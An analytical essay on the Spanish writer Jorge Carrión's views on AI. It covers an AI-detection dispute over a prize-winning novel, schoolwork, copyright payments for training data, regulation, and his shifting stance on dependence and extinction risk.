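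In July three well-known novelists, Cristina Rivera Garza, Selva Almada and Mónica Ojeda, unanimously awarded the Mexican publisher Almadía's first short-novel prize, worth 20,000 euros, to *Donde el agua trabaja* (Where the Water Works). They chose it from 2,204 manuscripts. It was the first novel by David Silva Rojas, a Peruvian criminal lawyer. Entrants had to declare that they had not used AI, even in part. The rules allowed disqualification on suspicion alone, according to *Según Pangram, 'Donde el agua trabaja' de David Silva Rojas es IA* (de Luis, 2026).

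El País ran the whole book through Pangram and published the result on 23 October, the day Silva Rojas was due to present the novel in Madrid. Pangram classed 99% of the novel and 97% of the author's answers in an interview as written by a language model. The 99% is a share of the text and does not measure how certain the verdict is. Almadía suspended the author's tour. Four days later Silva Rojas denied having used generative AI to create, write or revise the novel.

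On 6 November Almadía upheld the prize and asked El País for an apology. García Higueras (2026), in *La editorial Almadía mantiene el premio a la novela acusada*, reports that Almadía had examined the author's working materials with the help of technologists, lawyers and linguistic experts. The publisher also questioned whether companies from the global north should have the authority to validate Latin American writing. Almadía's statement contained no evidence or details, as the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación points out in *El escándalo que mueve la literatura en español*, and the publisher refused to show El País the materials.

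Pangram's low rate of false alarms makes a simple mistake unlikely. De Luis notes that the company claims a rate of 0.0041%, though it has an obvious interest in the figure. But neither Nakajima and Mizuno nor Karr and colleagues tested Spanish fiction. Herrerías did a few informal checks. One defence of the book was that Pangram did not recognise the voices of marginalised Latin Americans, so Herrerías gave it an interview with a leader of the Yanesha, an indigenous people of Peru. Another was that the narrator deliberately sounds like a machine, so Herrerías also tested a book of poems attributed to a fictional robot. Of all the texts Herrerías tried, Pangram flagged only the prize novel.

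The interview answers could support either explanation. Silva Rojas may have drafted them with a model as well, or Pangram may react to something in the way he writes. A new sample written under supervision would help to distinguish between the two.

Marco (2026), in *Donde la IA trabaja*, concludes that the novel is AI-written, based on Pangram, a stylometric analysis (a statistical comparison of style) and a public detector called Binoculars. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests Binoculars ranked machine-written abstracts above human ones only modestly more often than chance would. The Peruvian writer Brunella relied on reading the book instead. Eandi Cuttica reports that she counted the formula "It isn't X. It's Y" nearly thirty times and thinks a model assembled and polished the book from the author's own drafts and interviews. Karr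 and colleagues' results are compatible with that explanation. Writing the book this way would still break the prize's rules and contradict the author's denial, but he would have contributed more to it than "99%" suggests.

The public evidence suggests substantial use of AI but doesn't prove it. Almadía says it has drafts that point the other way, but nobody else can judge them while it keeps them private. Herrerías expects every prize and publisher to adopt detectors, and wants accused authors to be able to appeal using earlier versions, file data and working notes. Almadía's review was roughly this kind of appeal, except that the publisher judging it had also awarded the prize.

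The dispute probably bears out Carrión's forecast. In a milder case, the Japanese novelist Rie Qudan told reporters in January 2024, after winning the Akutagawa Prize, that about 5% of the winning book came word for word from ChatGPT. She kept the prize. Nobody can say how many other winners have used AI, because those who hide it successfully leave no record. Using a detector in the Almadía competition, as Carrión had proposed, would at least have raised the question before the jury voted.

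### Homework after ChatGPT

Carrión made his strongest claim about education in the interview with Marcuzzi. He said that schoolwork, plagiarism and assessment all needed rethinking because methods that had been good for judging a person's knowledge or employability three months earlier no longer made sense. The article opens with a shortened version of this remark, but in the full answer he limits it to tasks that an algorithm now does better.

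Carrión directs a master's degree in creative writing, yet no known column of his deals with classrooms or homework. His newspaper, *La Vanguardia*, did cover the subject on 15 January 2023, when Farreras and Bracero (2023) described a pupil called Aran whose class had to write an article for the school magazine during exam week. Aran offered to write it in a minute with ChatGPT. The teacher, curious but sceptical, asked whether 150 to 250 words of summary and opinion would do.

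An assessment stops working when the teacher can't tell who did it, which is not quite the reason Carrión gives. Calculators have long been better than children at arithmetic, but schools still test it without calculators. In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted answers by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students, in exams that real students took at home. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to notice 94% of the answers and on average gave them higher grades than those of real students. Carrión was therefore right about unsupervised written work, but the experiment is not evidence against oral exams or essays written in a classroom.

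AI detectors only partly protect the take-home essay. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely mislabel a human essay as "AI". But both also have a "mixed" label, and false accusations become much more common if an examiner counts that as AI too, so a school that wants to punish partial use has to accept more mistakes. Karr and colleagues advise against using a score as the only evidence of misconduct, and suggest looking at drafts and revision histories and asking students to explain their work.

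Carrión is more careless about universities in his press essay. He calls language models a "tremendous ally" for researchers who must publish to fulfil their contracts, and argues that by early 2023 human and machine results were no longer very different, since both consist of paraphrase, quotation and technical editing. But ChatGPT regularly invented its references at that time, a serious difference in an academic paper. He gave more useful advice in a September 2026 interview with Jiménez (2026), *Jorge Carrión, en entrevista con EL COMERCIO*. He said that a model can give a plausible answer without having the correct one, so users should ask for its sources and check them. He was talking about journalism, but a teacher could set the same source-checking as homework.

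## Copyright, regulation and his change of tone

In his March 2023 essay, Carrión describes a book trade in which software does much of the work. He discusses politics only in the last two passages, where he turns to who controls the software and who gets the money.

### Microsoft and the Juan March Foundation

Carrión writes that big companies put profit first, so states and international institutions must set up regulatory bodies. He cites Microsoft, which had invested 10 billion dollars in GPT and dismissed 10,000 employees, including the members of its ethics committee. "That numerical coincidence doesn't augur well," he adds.

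The two figures are roughly right, but they are less closely related than he implies. Microsoft announced the layoffs on 18 January 2023, when it had more than 200,000 employees, and blamed weaker customer spending. Five days later it announced a further multiyear investment in OpenAI, which newspapers put at 10 billion dollars. The timing does not show that the company cut jobs to pay for AI, or that AI had taken over the work.

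The detail about ethics is stronger, although Carrión names the wrong body. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the cuts had eliminated Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to its products. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven by the end. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and Aether, an advisory committee on AI ethics. The loss of the team that worked on products fits Carrión's argument quite well, since its members were the people most likely to delay a launch.

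Carrión offers the Juan March Foundation as a model to follow until regulators exist. This private cultural foundation in Madrid uses AI to analyse and manage information, and he says it never takes a new direction without assessing the effect on its entirely human staff. He gives no example of a project that the foundation changed or dropped after such an assessment, so it is unclear whether the assessments affect its decisions. The foundation also has no shareholders, which makes it easier to put staff first. Carrión himself says big companies will not be so scrupulous, so the foundation is a better model for museums and libraries than for Microsoft.

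In December 2023 he turned the example into a general rule, telling the University of Geneva students that every publisher, museum, school and newspaper should have an ethics commission to judge whether a use of AI would harm its employees. He had in mind the magazine *Sports Illustrated*, which he said had published a lot of articles written with ChatGPT to save 100 dollars. Whether AI had written the articles was disputed. The website Futurism had found product reviews on the magazine's site under the names of people who did not exist, with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher blamed an outside supplier, which insisted that humans had written the texts. In any case, a magazine that saves 100 dollars on an article usually does so at a freelancer's expense, and a commission that looks only at employees would overlook that freelancer, along with most literary translators and illustrators.

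States did set up regulators fairly quickly. Spain approved the statute of an agency to supervise AI in August 2023, and the EU's AI Act came into force a year later. Neither would have changed what happened at Microsoft. The Act restricts dangerous uses and requires companies that make large models to document those models, but a company can still dismiss its ethics staff. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, but they don't have to estimate how many jobs the system will eliminate.

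In Geneva, Carrión also called for a law on content. He regards Facebook, TikTok and Twitter as media companies that should have editors, as newspapers do. His model is Netflix, which would never show a film of a real rape. He thinks ChatGPT makes the matter more urgent because it produces text statistically, without checking whether it is true, and automated accounts that readers take for people can then publish it. He complained that experts at a round table had understood him to be defending censorship.

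The comparison with Netflix has a more practical weakness. Netflix chooses its titles before anyone sees them, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person when they ask, so an editor can't approve it beforehand. A law could require companies to test and filter their models, or make them liable for the damage the models do, but that would be closer to product safety than to editing.

### Who should get the money?

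Copyright gets one short paragraph at the end of the essay, which is both the most ambitious in it and the most compressed. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Language models exist thanks to texts written by humanity, and so to language, "our great heritage".
2. Corporations will make millions from the models.
3. Those profits must return to "the creators of words and their legitimate owners", which means rethinking copyright.
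4. In the medium or long term, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work) seems the fairest solution.

The third step does not follow from the first. If the companies took the language, they owe everyone who speaks it, since it belongs to all of them, but if they took particular works, they owe the writers or rights holders. "Creators of words" could mean either group.

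Carrión describes the training data as the work of ordinary internet users as well as professional writers. In the introduction to *Los campos electromagnéticos*, he writes that on the internet we are all writers. He lists the kinds of text that people have collected and processed: poetry and journalism, but also Amazon reviews, blog posts, quiz questions and spam.

The choice greatly affects the size of each payment. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about 3,000 dollars for each of some 480,000 titles. Divided among everyone in the United States, the same money would come to less than five dollars each. It would fund a basic income of 600 euros a month for Spain's 49 million residents for little more than a day.

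Payments for training texts therefore could not fund a basic income, and Carrión does not say what would. His two proposals make better sense as answers to separate problems. Companies would soon pay authors for copying their works, and the state would later use taxes to pay everyone. The reason for the second payment would be that machines had taken work from people in every trade, including those who had never published anything. His timetable is consistent with this reading. But the common heritage then gives no reason to pay authors in particular, so their claim depends on the copying.

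Carrión makes even that claim harder to state in the book's introduction, where he writes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce text without plagiarising a single phrase from the internet. If this were true, his case for payment would be weaker, because authors could object to the copying that training involves but not to anything a model writes. But the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown it to be false in 2020, when they got GPT-2 to repeat hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including news headlines and people's contact details. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce.

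The question also applies, on a small scale, to Carrión's retrained GPT-2, which Taller Estampa trained partly on books by other writers that had formed him as a reader. The essay covers only corporations and their profits, so it isn't clear whether a literary experiment would owe those writers anything.

### What authors have been paid so far

In Geneva, Carrión recalled that seventy years ago Spanish authors found it very hard to collect royalties, because publishers avoided paying when they could. The literary agent Carmen Balcells campaigned for legal protection and for authors to receive 10% of sales. He told the story to show that writers' great problem has always been other people: publishers, agents and newspaper editors.

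Payment for training is difficult to arrange because nobody can reliably calculate how much of a chatbot's answer comes from a given novel. Balcells could demand a percentage because a publisher can count the copies of a book. Payment for training has to take some other form, such as a fixed sum per title or a collective fee that a rights organisation divides among authors.

At the start of 2026, no law in Spain, the wider EU or the United States entitled authors to payment simply because a company had trained a model on their work. A 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access and analyse them by machine, even for profit, unless the rights holder has objected in a form that software can read. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have also had to adopt a policy for respecting such objections and publish a summary of their training data. An author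 who objects gains the right to refuse such use, but is paid only if a company then offers to buy permission. Lawyers disagree about whether the directive, which predates ChatGPT, covers generative AI. In January 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee backed a report calling for fair payment, but such reports are not binding.

In November 2024 Spain's Ministry of Culture published a draft decree that would have let rights organisations license large numbers of works collectively for AI training, including works by authors who were not members, unless those authors opted out. The scheme came closer than any other to Carrión's idea of sharing out the profits from a common stock of texts, but many writers and artists rejected it because they saw it as giving away their consent, probably for very little money. The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

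In the United States, the outcome depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The 1.5 billion dollar settlement therefore resolved a piracy claim and did not set a price for training. It covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, which excludes most books published in Spain.

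Private contracts have moved faster. Prisa, the group that publishes El País, signed an agreement with OpenAI in March 2024 on undisclosed terms. Later that year, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors 2,500 dollars per book for a three-year AI training licence and kept the same amount for itself. Carrión's "legitimate owners" are therefore often companies, which may not pass the money on to the people who write.

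### From allies to dependence

Carrión's earliest statements already combine fascination and alarm. In 2020 he told the magazine Gatopardo that he had begun to study how cultural content is made and distributed because he sensed "a mystery, something fascinating" underneath. A year later he published *Membrana*, in which AIs have exterminated humanity. He told the Geneva students that he hadn't planned this and had begun writing with the idea that his narrators had only built museums. They don't turn bad until page 80. Telos' *Poéticas del algoritmo* nevertheless finds the novel less ominous than *Frankenstein* or *Terminator*, and takes from it the idea that rule by machines need not be as bad as technophobes think. The novel's plot is poor evidence of what Carrión expected to happen, but he was clearly considering dark possibilities before ChatGPT.

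The introduction to *Los campos electromagnéticos* probably belongs to the same period, because the published extract treats GPT-3 as the latest model and never mentions ChatGPT. In it, Carrión invites "our technological allies" to join the old art of storytelling. He also writes that the speed at which they improve gives him vertigo, and that corporations have concentrated cultural power and "hijack" people's attention to collect data.

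Carrión's warmest remarks date from March 2023. He told Marcuzzi that the spirit of the age was coexistence, that humans and machines were allies, and that people should be less dramatic about the matter. When Marcuzzi asked whether a relationship without domination was possible, Carrión thought so, "because the opposite is dystopia", which is a reason to want such a relationship but not to expect it. He added that algorithms already control the stock market and dominate the economy, so even at his most hopeful he thought part of the dystopia had arrived. His essay that month describes generative AI as "spurting cheerfully towards an ambiguous future".

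By December 2023 he was talking more about how people use and abuse AI. He said in Geneva that the danger lies in which humans will control the technology, which is neither good nor bad "by design", and he dismissed talk of an apocalypse. He told the students that GPT-4 already wrote better than 90% of Spaniards, and that the general standard of writing might rise if people learned to check and correct its drafts. He had earlier forecast that writers would become editors, but he had no plans to write with GPT-4 himself for the moment, because he writes journalism quickly and enjoys it, whereas he dislikes editing.

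No column of his about AI is known from 2024, but an interview in La Tercera very probably dates from June or July of that year. In it he called human decision-makers, not AIs or robots, the enemy, a more headline-friendly version of what he had said in Geneva about six months earlier. The interview's summary gives no year but mentions that he was back in Chile after ten years. Plataforma Arte & Medios' *Ficciones generativas*, the announcement of an exhibition in Santiago, lists him as a speaker on 12 and 13 June and includes a podcast series of his from 2024.

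In September 2026 he sounded gloomier. Jiménez reports that Carrión saw reality as somewhere between utopia and dystopia, but currently closer to dystopia. He warned that AI platforms try to keep users interacting and can create a dependence similar in some ways to the one created by social networks with their infinite scroll. He also mentioned AI's use of energy and water, and suggested that people decide for themselves which uses they really need.

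Some of this change comes from the different occasions. In March 2023 he was launching a playful book made with language models and speaking at an art museum in Buenos Aires. In 2026 a newspaper asked him about AI in general, soon after people at Anthropic had warned about the risks of their own technology. He also already knew about the environmental cost. His 2022 book *Todos los museos son novelas de ciencia ficción* includes *Anatomy of an AI System*, a work by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler that maps the raw materials, labour and data behind a single Amazon loudspeaker. His complaint about captured attention dates back at least to the introduction, where he aimed it at Instagram, Amazon Prime Video and similar services.

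Carrión does seem to have changed his mind about chatbots. In Geneva he had claimed that they were neutral by design, but he later compared them to infinite scroll, which is designed to keep people looking. A chatbot that holds its users in a similar way is not neutral by design. Jiménez paraphrases most of the conversation, so the comparison may have been looser in Carrión's own words. But it changes more than his tone, because it moves part of the blame from the people who use chatbots to the way companies build them.

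His remedy also changed for the worse. He asked states to regulate in 2023, but in 2026 he recommended reflection and personal choice, perhaps because the question was how to live with AI. Personal choice may help with dependence, but it does little to reduce energy use. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. That figure leaves out training, and long tasks use far more, but a reader who gives up a few questions a day will save almost no energy. Governments and companies decide how many data centres to build and what powers them, as Carrión argued in 2023.

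### Why he rejects extinction

El Comercio's headline for the 2026 interview quotes Carrión saying that AI is not going to make us extinct. In Jiménez's paraphrase, his reason is that AI systems still depend on people to maintain data centres and energy sources, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working.

He also distrusts the story because it comes from fiction, which he said has shown artificial life since *Frankenstein* as a creation bound to rebel against its creators. He gave the example of Bob and Alice, two AI systems that developed their own language and that he had put into *Membrana*. The media find such episodes very attractive, yet anyone can now ask ChatGPT or Claude to invent a language. This is a fair warning about journalism, but it has no bearing on whether a later system could be dangerous, since an old literary fear can still turn out to be justified.

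The argument from dependence is sound, but only for the present, as the word "still" indicates. Engineers are trying to automate factories, power stations and repairs, and each success would weaken the argument. Even today it applies only to a system that wants to go on existing and understands what it needs. A person who used AI to design a pathogen would not care whether the data centres kept running afterwards.

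Being needed also does not protect people from lesser harms. In March 2023 Carrión had cited slavery to Marcuzzi as an example of what domination leads to. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved for almost everything, yet did not treat them any more gently because of it.
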